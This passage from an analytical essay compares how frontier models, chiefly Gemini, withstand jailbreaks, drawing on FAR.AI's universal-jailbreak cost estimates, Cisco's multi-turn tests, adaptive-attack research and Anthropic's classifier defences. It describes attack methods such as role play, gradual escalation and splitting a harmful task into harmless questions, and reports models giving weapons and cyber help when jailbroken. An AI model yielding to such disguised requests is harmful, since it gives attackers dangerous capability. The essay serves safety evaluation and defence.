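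These errors probably make Gemini look safer than it was. If the graders missed a quarter of an attack's successes, an attack that worked every time would score about 75%, barely enough to count as universal. Many attacks passed, so the graders presumably miss fewer successes when an attack works well. But some attacks that narrowly failed may have worked often enough to count as universal.

Timm and colleagues found the following numbers of universal jailbreaks, counting an attack once even if it worked in several domains:

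| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Against Gemini, 46% of the attacks the red-teamer designed were universal in at least one domain, compared with 1.8% of the random attacks. Someone with the same skill and tools could therefore expect about half of their attacks to succeed. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to a particular model, and Timm and colleagues think tailoring them would produce even more jailbreaks.

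Expertise mostly helped the attacker exploit the same weak points more efficiently. Across Gemini and Grok, the expert's attacks tended to do best in the same domains as random attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert's attacks were also more likely than random ones to work in three or more domains.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the results of the two searches and reports 249 "distinct" universal jailbreaks of Gemini. The attacks draw on the same 67 techniques, so many are probably variations on a few successful ideas, and Google may have fewer than 249 separate vulnerabilities to fix.

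### What a jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost

The headline cost is a simple average:

$$\text{average cost}=\frac{\text{money spent on the search}}{\text{universal jailbreaks found}}$$

FAR.AI's random search against Gemini found 18 jailbreaks at $278 each, so FAR.AI must have spent about $5,000, or $5 for each of the 1,000 attacks. The first round alone took 40,000 prompts, so the average prompt cost at most 12.5 cents.

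With only 18 successes, the success rate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 28 successes per thousand attacks, which would put the average cost of a successful attack between roughly $180 and $440, cheap even at the upper end.

The average is also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, the 67 techniques and a set of test requests. Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing models, but not for working out how much an attacker without these tools would have to spend. A beginner would first have to collect the techniques and learn to combine them, while an experienced jailbreaker might need only a few tries.

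For a closer estimate, Timm and colleagues calculated what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak and be confident that it was reliable. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails more than half of them, and tests the survivors on 103 requests. In simplified notation, the expected cost is:

$$C=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot r$$

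Here c̄ is the average price of a prompt and s̄ is the share of candidates that pass the first test. V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try V/W candidates. The factor r is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they resemble one another, because an attacker who picks candidates at random will take longer to find a success if all the successes are variations on one idea.

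The short first test saves most of the money. If 2% of candidates pass it, the attacker needs an average of about 10 prompts per candidate (8 + 0.02 × 95) instead of 103.

The table gives the resulting estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns show how many plain requests, with no jailbreak applied, Google's system rejected before the model wrote anything:

| Domain | Cost with a short first test | Cost without it | Technical requests blocked | Openly harmful requests blocked |
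|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $307 | $3,300 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Biological | more than $14,200, if one exists | more than $14,200, if one exists | 97.2% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $393 | $2,800 | 0% | 0% |
| Explosives | $316 | $1,900 | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber attacks | $581 | $6,200 | 0% | 0% |

The estimates depend on the attacker's method. Testing every candidate in full would cost six to eleven times as much. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the first test, Gemini's median cost across the domains ranged from $285 to $3,300. In every variation, Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini came next, while Claude and GPT had no measured cost.

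The $14,200 figure is a lower limit for cases in which the search found no universal jailbreak. If one exists, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least that much. The same number appears for every model and domain without a success, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of each safeguard. Gemini's protection in biology may be much weaker or stronger than Claude's, and this test would not show the difference.

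The gap of more than a hundredfold between the best and worst models, cited in the leaderboard's publicity, is for Grok. For Gemini, the gap is about fiftyfold ($278 versus $14,200).

### Did the attacks face Google's filters?

FAR.AI used Google's API, so its attacks had to get past both the model and any filters Google runs there. It did not test the Gemini app, which may have different filters, so the results may not carry over exactly to the app.

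Google's system stopped nearly all of the plain biological requests before Gemini could answer, but none of those about explosives, nuclear material or cyber attacks. This suggests that the filters protected the biological domain much better than the others, where most of the protection appears to have come from Gemini's own refusals. That is uncertain because a filter can also replace an answer with an ordinary-looking refusal, which FAR.AI would have counted as the model's own.

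The lack of blocking is most surprising for cyber attacks, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached Google's alert threshold in that domain. OpenAI's system blocked 80.6% of the technical cyber requests and 94.4% of the openly harmful ones.

When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests undisguised ten times, as a stubborn but unskilled user might, Gemini gave a harmful answer to only one of them. Refusal training therefore stops people who ask directly, even repeatedly, but hundreds of disguises assembled from known techniques got past the same model's refusals.

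The filter may well have helped prevent the random search from finding a universal jailbreak in biology, but blocking plain requests can't fully explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked almost none of the plain chemical requests, and the search still found no universal jailbreak there. OpenAI may have filters that act later, or may have trained the model better.

### The limits of the comparison

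The researchers mostly chose settings that favoured the defence. They ran Gemini at its highest reasoning level, which usually gives a model a better chance to notice that something is wrong. They also wrote every attack in advance, including any follow-up message, so the attacks did not adapt to the model's answers.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, because running a new search against each model would have been too expensive at this scale. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

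The results are stronger evidence against Gemini and Grok than in favour of Claude and GPT, because a model could pass this easy test and still fail a harder one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed FAR.AI's benchmark, which is called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards because it only requires a model to withstand readily available attacks that other companies already have working defences against.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that every weakness FAR.AI found could be fixed with methods that rival companies already use. It also claims that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a web search. FAR.AI redacted attack details from the public report and sent the full version to the companies before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

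For this comparison, FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026, three months before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Google's newer models have different safeguards, so the $278 figure should not be applied to Argon.

### Attacks that develop over a conversation

FAR.AI used fixed attacks, whereas the technology company Cisco adapted some of its attacks to the model's responses. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over several messages. In the longer attacks, the attackers changed their approach after a refusal, took on roles, split a request into smaller parts or escalated gradually.

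Single prompts succeeded about 18% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, and attacks over several messages succeeded 73% of the time. This increase of 55 percentage points was among the study's clearest signs that single-prompt tests can mislead. Over several messages, the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and reached between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate over several messages, about 8%, although it had done relatively badly on single prompts.

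The 73% is a share of individual attacks, so it cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks. An individual attack may take several messages to succeed once, then fail on the next question. But the two studies had similar results. Gemini resisted plain or isolated requests far better than it resisted people who had a method for getting around its safeguards, and the best competing models resisted both.

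*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a different kind of conversational test. In February 2026, testers from Klempner's employer, Alice, a company that tests AI safeguards, posed as lone attackers and used only ordinary persuasion, at first hinting at their harmful aims without stating them. In one 54-page conversation, a model gave detailed help with dangerous biological materials, from acquisition to use. In another, a model refused a request about an explosive device, then answered it after the tester added a single word.

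Alice used better judges than most such studies. Specialists with doctoral-level knowledge of chemistry and biology reviewed the answers for safety, accuracy and practical usefulness. An answer counted as a failure only if they considered it both highly unsafe and usable in practice.

Klempner does not name the models, so none of these failures can be attributed to Gemini. The test shows that some leading models could be persuaded to give usable help in early 2026, and that gradual persuasion deserves as much attention as technical tricks. Klempner also reports that a researcher jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within two days of its launch in June 2026. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the same model a month later, which illustrates that a clean result on its benchmark is little guarantee that a model cannot be jailbroken.

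### From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3.5

The earliest documented failure among these tests came from fine-tuning. In February 2025, FAR.AI reported on the strongest models that customers could fine-tune, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A summary on its research page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* describes their guardrails as "illusory and easily removed". OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the same weakness. A defence that recognises disguised prompts does little to stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

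An independent researcher posted the most direct comparison of later Gemini generations on an online forum in 2026. The researcher had written a prompt to generate examples of misbehaving AI agents and noticed that, with small changes, it worked as a jailbreak. They tried it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 harmful requests from the ClearHarm collection. A language model graded the answers, and only a perfect score for specific, convincing help counted as a success. Subject experts did not check the answers.

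Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with about 96% of the requests when its reasoning was off. Turning reasoning on did not help. The model still accepted the false setting immediately and used the extra reasoning to make its harmful answer more detailed. Reasoning made Gemini 3 and 3.1 more resistant, though both remained far from immune. Gemini 3.5 Flash was more resistant than either, but it still gave several fully harmful answers with reasoning off.

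This suggests that Google changed its training between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 so that the model uses its reasoning to judge whether a request is safe. But the researcher began warning companies about the prompt in September 2025, two months before Google released Gemini 3. If the warning reached Google, its engineers may have trained the newer models against this particular prompt. Testing one prompt isn't enough to tell whether Google made a general improvement or only fixed this weakness.

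Gemini 3.5 Flash may also have gained a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and cuts off dangerous answers. With reasoning on, 115 of its 179 replies were shorter than 40 tokens, which is consistent with such a monitor but doesn't prove that one exists.

Cyber requests were Gemini 3.1 Pro's worst category in this study. It answered 26 of 29 with reasoning off and 19 with reasoning on. FAR.AI, however, estimated that a universal cyber jailbreak of the same model cost more to find than one for chemistry, explosives or nuclear material. The two results are compatible, because a single prompt may work particularly well in one domain even if most random combinations work badly there. Gemini's safeguards against cyber misuse failed often in both sets of results.

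The forum study also found that Gemini answered a noticeable share of the requests without any jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI got a harmful answer to only one plain request in 360. The difference is probably due to the choice of requests. Some ClearHarm questions concern well-documented facts, which Google's rules allow Gemini to discuss, while FAR.AI selected questions with little innocent use. A low refusal rate on a test like ClearHarm may therefore reflect permissive rules rather than a broken safeguard.

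Progress has been uneven across types of harm. FAR.AI has also measured whether models agree to write persuasive messages on extreme topics, which relates to the misuse that Google calls harmful manipulation. In August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in nearly every case when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory, as did one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. All of the models tried less often on plainly harmful topics, but the lowest rate was still about a quarter.

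FAR.AI's later update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports in its subtitle that GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had worsened. The testers didn't need a jailbreak to get these results, so the finding is about what Google trained Gemini to refuse rather than how well its refusals withstand pressure.

### The Gemini 4 generation

The newest figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public competitions to collect new attacks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that one attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon will succeed. The attempts include single prompts and longer conversations. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that companies cannot train on them.

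Gray Swan published results for Gemini 4 Neon, a later model in the same family as Argon, on 18 November 2026. They can be compared with those for two OpenAI models listed a day earlier:

| Model | Chance of success per attempt, chemical | Chance of success per attempt, biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts to have an even chance of breaking Neon's chemical safeguards, and about 50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's. For biology, the numbers would be 11 and 24. In practice, attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder to get answered than others, and an attacker may learn from failures or lose the account after too many.

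In Neon's test, one harmful answer counts as a success, whereas FAR.AI required an attack to work on three quarters of the requests in a domain, so Neon's results don't establish whether Google has met FAR.AI's standard since July. OpenAI's models kept a clear lead on this kind of test, though the gap was far smaller than the one FAR.AI found between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's data, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The article reports a much better result for Google on prompt injection, where Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best of all the models tested, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks.

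Google has worked hard to defend against prompt injection, including through adversarial training of Gemini 2.5, and its recent models now lead on that test. Their weaker results on weapons requests are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to make models robust. They may reflect different priorities, or the fact that weapons requests come from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows.

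### Would the answers have helped an attacker?

The most alarming claim about Gemini is also the least well supported. In late 2025, the South Korean company Aim Intelligence said it had jailbroken Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes and obtained instructions for making the smallpox virus. It also said the model had built a website with instructions for sarin and homemade explosives. Android Authority, which reported the claims in *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025), took the account from the Korean *Maeil Business Newspaper* and had asked Google for comment.

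The testers themselves called the smallpox instructions "viable". The press account gives no success rate, names no outside expert who checked the answers, and does not describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The later tests make it believable that someone could jailbreak Gemini 3 Pro quickly, but they are not evidence that the instructions would have worked. A language model can write a long, confident-sounding protocol containing a mistake that would make it fail, and only a specialist would notice.

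FAR.AI's much more careful study leaves the same question open. Its graders checked that an answer was detailed, relevant and complete enough for an expert to assess, but nobody assessed whether it was correct. The graders' work was checked by experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology. The 231 successful expert attacks on Gemini are stronger evidence that its safeguards failed than that it provided real help.

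Jailbreaking can also make a model less competent, because disguising a request makes the task harder. In the forum study, about a dozen of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers began with harmful content and then repeated themselves endlessly. Timm and colleagues do not think defenders can rely on this effect, citing 2026 research that found the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of CBRN jailbreaks, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Cohere, but no version of Gemini. The typical success rate on the paper's own questions rose from 33.8% for plain requests to 86.0% for requests nested inside role play. Two people classified each answer as safe or unsafe, which is a stronger check than an automatic grader alone, but they did not test whether the instructions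 worked.

An amateur may be unable to carry out even a correct biological protocol, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. Cyber attackers face less of an obstacle because they can run a model's code, see whether it works and ask for a correction within minutes. An inaccurate first answer therefore does little to stop them. Cyber was also one of the domains in which Google's API had blocked none of FAR.AI's plain requests.

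## Can safeguards made by training hold against a determined attacker?

Refusal training alone probably cannot hold against someone with skill, time and the freedom to keep trying. After a decade of work, researchers still cannot make much simpler models fully robust, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether a language model is robust. The developers whose models have best resisted attack put separate classifiers around the model, and at least one of them, Anthropic, expects some jailbreaks to succeed anyway. Imperfect safeguards may be good enough if they make an attack slow, expensive and easy to notice, but nobody can yet use tests of the safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

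### The lesson from image classifiers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, bases his pessimism on image classifiers. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he shows a photograph of a cat that a leading model labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the model is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole. Researchers have known about this weakness for about ten years and have written more than 9,000 papers on it. The best results on a standard test seemed to be improving steadily in 2020, but they levelled off over the next four years.

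The defences failed even though they were easy to test. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use the same mathematics to adjust the picture so that the error grows. Carlini says this lets him find out within two days whether a defence works. In one demonstration, he tested a defence from a top security conference. The inventors' own test attack had made the model more accurate instead of less. He reversed the attack by changing one character of the code, and the accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

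A program can calculate whether a label is wrong, but language models have no equivalent test because nobody has written a formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, adds that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, so a developer can't simply automate the search for the worst case.

After the talk, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because an image has about a million continuously adjustable values, while a prompt may have a thousand fragments of text, each chosen from about 100,000. But that still allows 10^5000 prompts, and he doubted that anyone knew how to check a defence against them. So his main worry is that nobody could tell whether a developer had succeeded.

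Two other differences favour the developer. The attackers in the image research had full access to the model, which Gemini's customers do not have. And an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a language model can decline anything that looks suspicious. Rando and colleagues consider a similar argument, that developers only have to prevent certain outputs and can ignore the context. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to define which outputs to prevent. Declining everything suspicious also means refusing many harmless requests.

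The comparison with images is a good reason not to depend on refusals, though it doesn't prove that they must fail. Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the 2025 paper. They cite Carlini, concede that total robustness to jailbreaks "might not be possible", and recommend adding other protections to refusal training.

### Attackers who adapt

A developer has to choose a defence before release, and attackers can then look for whatever it misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside companies that depend on such defences.

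Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect a model against new ones. They make an exception for methods that generate new attacks throughout training, which gave image classifiers meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training uses fixed collections of jailbreaks, so the exception does not apply to it.

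The experiments don't show how many resources a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately used plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary chips offers no deep protection. Such a defence may still be useful to a company that wants to stop amateurs.

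Developers can also respond after release if they keep the weights private. Anthropic did so in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls three days after the model's release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By the end of the month, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government had lifted the controls.

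The repair took less than three weeks, but Anthropic knew what to repair because Amazon's researchers had reported the technique. A criminal who found it would have kept quiet. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work, so a developer that answers every attack this way may gradually make its model less useful. And no repair can protect a copy of the weights that someone has already stolen.

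### Trying again and again

Even a very reliable safeguard can fail if an attacker has enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of getting past a model's refusals on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. A program can send 300 prompts in minutes, so a refusal rate of 99% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

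In practice the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over many requests, and the model always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest. Repeating a refused request would then never work, so the formula overestimates the chance that a persistent amateur will succeed. It underestimates the chance for a skilled attacker, who learns from failures and, if he finds a universal jailbreak, may raise his chance on the next question from 1% to 75% or more.

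An attacker may also need more than one answer, since a long project requires many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, getting eight answers would take 800 attempts on average.

Detection matters more than any of this, because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt leads the developer to close the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is:

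$$S=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

For p = 1%, the results are:

| Chance that a failed attempt closes the account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

A monitor that catches only one failed attempt in 20 cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about one in six. But if he can open ten accounts, most of that benefit disappears. The effectiveness of monitoring therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new account, which is a reason to check identities before giving people access to the most dangerous capabilities.

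The 1% is only an illustration, and some systems do far better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that Anthropic had built to block questions about CBRN weapons. Red-teamers working for bounties tried to find jailbreaks that worked on a set of eight such questions. Against one system, they found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, or one per 113,000. A vulnerability counted as serious if the same attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

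With only two successes, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, an attacker who needs tens of thousands of prompts gives the developer many chances to notice him. The developer can then stop a persistent attacker with a fairly weak monitor, whereas at a 1% success rate it needs a very good one.

### Harmless questions that add up to a harmful task

An attacker can also split a harmful task into many questions that are each harmless on their own, which Shah and colleagues include among the attacks that a red team should try. For the fraudulent bank email, he might ask for a polite reminder about an unfinished form, ask in another conversation how companies lay out their customer emails, and combine the pieces himself. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not stop him, because he doesn't use one and the model answers each question as its developer intended. Monitoring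 may fail too, since harmless questions give it little to flag.

This argument is strongest against the idea that perfect refusals would solve misuse. It is weaker as a prediction of disaster, because the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, and an amateur who wants to build a weapon usually lacks that knowledge. The model mostly saves him time if every piece of information is easy to find, but if one piece is rare and dangerous, he will struggle to make a request for it look innocent.

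Cyber attacks fit this reassuring picture less well, since a hacker's tasks often look the same as a defender's. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists activities that have a high potential for harm but are also part of a security professional's daily work, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Whether these activities are legitimate depends on who is doing them and with what authorisation, and a single request isn't enough to establish either. Anthropic intends to block them in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting them to people it trusts.

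Developers can make this kind of attack harder by judging more than one message at a time. Shah and colleagues suggest that monitors could use a person's earlier conversations, other people's conversations and background information about the user. Each addition makes a pattern easier to see, but costs more and intrudes further on privacy. An attacker can still spread the questions across several accounts, or across companies that don't share records.

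Anthropic has dealt with a narrower version of the problem, in which an attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through one long prompt. Its earlier system checked prompts and answers separately, and some attacks got past both checks. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt check with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. In their tests, this roughly halved the number of serious vulnerabilities per query, but it doesn't help when the pieces arrive on different days.

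Capability suppression avoids the difficulty in principle, because a model can't supply a missing fact however innocent the request seems. But methods that edit a model after training leave much of the knowledge recoverable, and a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous text that an attacker supplies.

### Raising the cost of an attack

The usual answer to these arguments is that safeguards don't have to be unbreakable to be useful. A safeguard that takes a month of expert work to break will stop most of the people who might want to break it. By this standard, Anthropic's classifiers did fairly well. Red-teamers needed an average of 27 hours to find the attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older system. They found only one such attack against its replacement, and it took 100 hours.

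Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another, both of which had worked against the older classifiers. A model this inaccurate gives unreliable guidance for a dangerous experiment. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find such jailbreaks.

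A safeguard that is hard to break protects less than it seems to if only the first attacker has to do the work. Someone may spend 100 hours finding a jailbreak and then post it online, where the next person can copy it in a minute. The jailbreak then works until the developer finds and blocks it. Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, as FAR.AI stresses in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

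Whether the cost is high enough depends on who is attacking. The $278 that FAR.AI estimated for Gemini 3.1 Pro would deter almost no one with a serious plan. The minimum of $14,000 that it estimated for the best-defended models might discourage a lone amateur, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The developer has to rely on such groups already having other means, so that the model adds little.

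### Several layers at once

Another response to the critics is defence in depth, which combines several safeguards on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real safeguards are somewhere in between. Shah and colleagues describe the failures of different detection methods as only "somewhat" unrelated, and noted in 2025 that research on combining circuit breakers with probes had not measured the benefit.

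Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past the model and every filter they tested, including combinations of filters and Google's commercial product Model Armor. The tests used prompt injection, and the automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a useful but limited part of a defence, since they stop less sophisticated attackers.

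Layers help more when one covers a known weakness of another. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original design, in which one classifier checks the model's answers and blocks many common jailbreaks, while a second checks the prompts for attempts to get around the first. Cunningham and colleagues later added probes like those around Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the probes detected different signs of misuse than a separate classifier did. Their final system, which uses a probe as the first check, refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original design.

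In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on this final system got answers to all eight questions with as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That result is impressive, but Anthropic's previous version gives reason for caution. The bounty hunters had found no such attack on that version either, yet expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

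### What Fable 5 shows about training

Anthropic depends heavily on these layers for Fable 5, which is the same underlying system as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. The public version still has the dangerous capabilities, so the safeguards have to keep users from reaching them.

Fable 5's protection combines refusal training, classifiers that monitor each conversation, access controls, and later analysis of misuse patterns. Anthropic set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only safe material. When a classifier blocks a cyber request, the user is told and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes a false alarm less annoying than an outright refusal would be, but attackers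 also learn when they have failed to get past the classifier.

The margin causes some harmless requests from ordinary users to be blocked, and Anthropic treats its size as adjustable. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later reduction, after which the biology classifiers blocked far fewer harmless requests.

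SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information from Anthropic's Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the evidence did not show a bypass of its core safeguards. Schneier on Security's short post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view but included no test of its own.

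The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic considers an answer within the safety margin a minor failure, and it found that several weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers obtained. This is a sensible way to judge danger, but it also lets the company whose model failed decide that the failure was minor. Anthropic does say, however, that US government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

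FAR.AI found no universal attack on Fable 5, but this is weak evidence about refusal training by itself because FAR.AI attacked the whole system, including the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers matter most. They compared two sets of classifiers guarding two different Claude models and did not expect the difference between the models to affect the outcome much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. To learn what training contributes, someone would have to run the same attacks on the same model with the classifiers switched off.

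Classifiers are also trained, and attackers can fool them for the same general reasons they can fool the model. Their practical advantage is that each has one narrow job, so the developer can make a classifier stricter or replace it within weeks without damaging the model's other abilities. Anthropic still considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

### Weaker safeguards for weaker models

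Google can also defend its record with the inability argument, which is that a model that can't contribute to severe harm doesn't need strict safeguards. By this reasoning, the jailbreaks of Gemini 3 Pro were tolerable because Google had judged that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL).

The reasoning is sound if the capability tests are right, but they can be wrong. Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do. The model may also become more useful after release, when outsiders build software around it that the testers didn't have. And the threshold rests on uncertain estimates of what attackers need.

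A capability test that wrongly shows a model is harmless is especially dangerous because the developer will also have settled for weaker refusals and fewer checks, leaving no other safeguard to compensate. The opposite mistake causes some unnecessary refusals, which the developer can correct later. Alert thresholds reduce the danger of underestimating a model only if the tests give warning in time.

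The reply also becomes less useful as models improve, and Google's findings on Argon have already weakened it. A developer in that position needs evidence that the safeguards work before the capability tests are conclusive.

### Red-teaming a safety case

Shah and colleagues propose getting this evidence by red-teaming a safety case. The developer writes out its argument, the red team identifies its assumptions and looks for cases where they fail, and the developer then decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

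This is more informative than counting successful jailbreaks. Even a thousand may not matter if the developer expects some to succeed and relies on monitoring to catch the users, but one may matter a great deal if a single classifier is the only safeguard.

The red team has to cover every route to the capability, including fine-tuning services and stolen weights. Shah and colleagues suggest combining human testers, AI systems that generate attacks, automated search, and attacks aimed at a specific safeguard. They also want developers to repeat the assessment periodically, because new kinds of attack may appear quickly.

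Shah and colleagues would give the red team inside knowledge or weakened safeguards, but these advantages are hard to calibrate. For example, if a classifier normally blocks anything it rates at least 50% likely to be harmful, the developer could raise the threshold to 70% during the test. If the red team still fails, the normal setting should be safer. But nobody knows how many extra hours of work by a real attacker this advantage equals.

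If a red team finds no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 570 hours, according to a standard statistical bound at 95% confidence. Ten people working full time could put in that many hours in about a week and a half. This calculation assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers and search in the same way, but real attackers may be more or less effective. Nasr and colleagues point out more generally that failing to break a defence never proves it robust.

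To estimate the risk from such a result, the developer would also need to know how many people will attempt a jailbreak, how much a successful one would help them, and how much harm they could then do. Red-teaming measures none of these. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that early safety cases will rely heavily on qualitative evidence and that developers have no established way to turn test results into a number that clearly justifies a release.

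Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other partners are drafting a scale that might fill part of this gap. It rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak's rating can therefore change over time. One that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software would rate highly, but its rating would fall to zero once every security scanner could detect the flaw. A shared scale would help companies decide what to fix first, but it wouldn't measure the chance that other jailbreaks remain undiscovered.

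Without an agreed number, the company's leaders have to decide how much safety is enough, and more safety usually means slower releases, higher computing costs or more annoyed customers. One commenter on the online announcement of the 2025 paper was happy with the plan but thought that safety at Google DeepMind, as at Anthropic, depended more on getting leadership to accept "moderately costly things" than on better plans or better work from the safety team.

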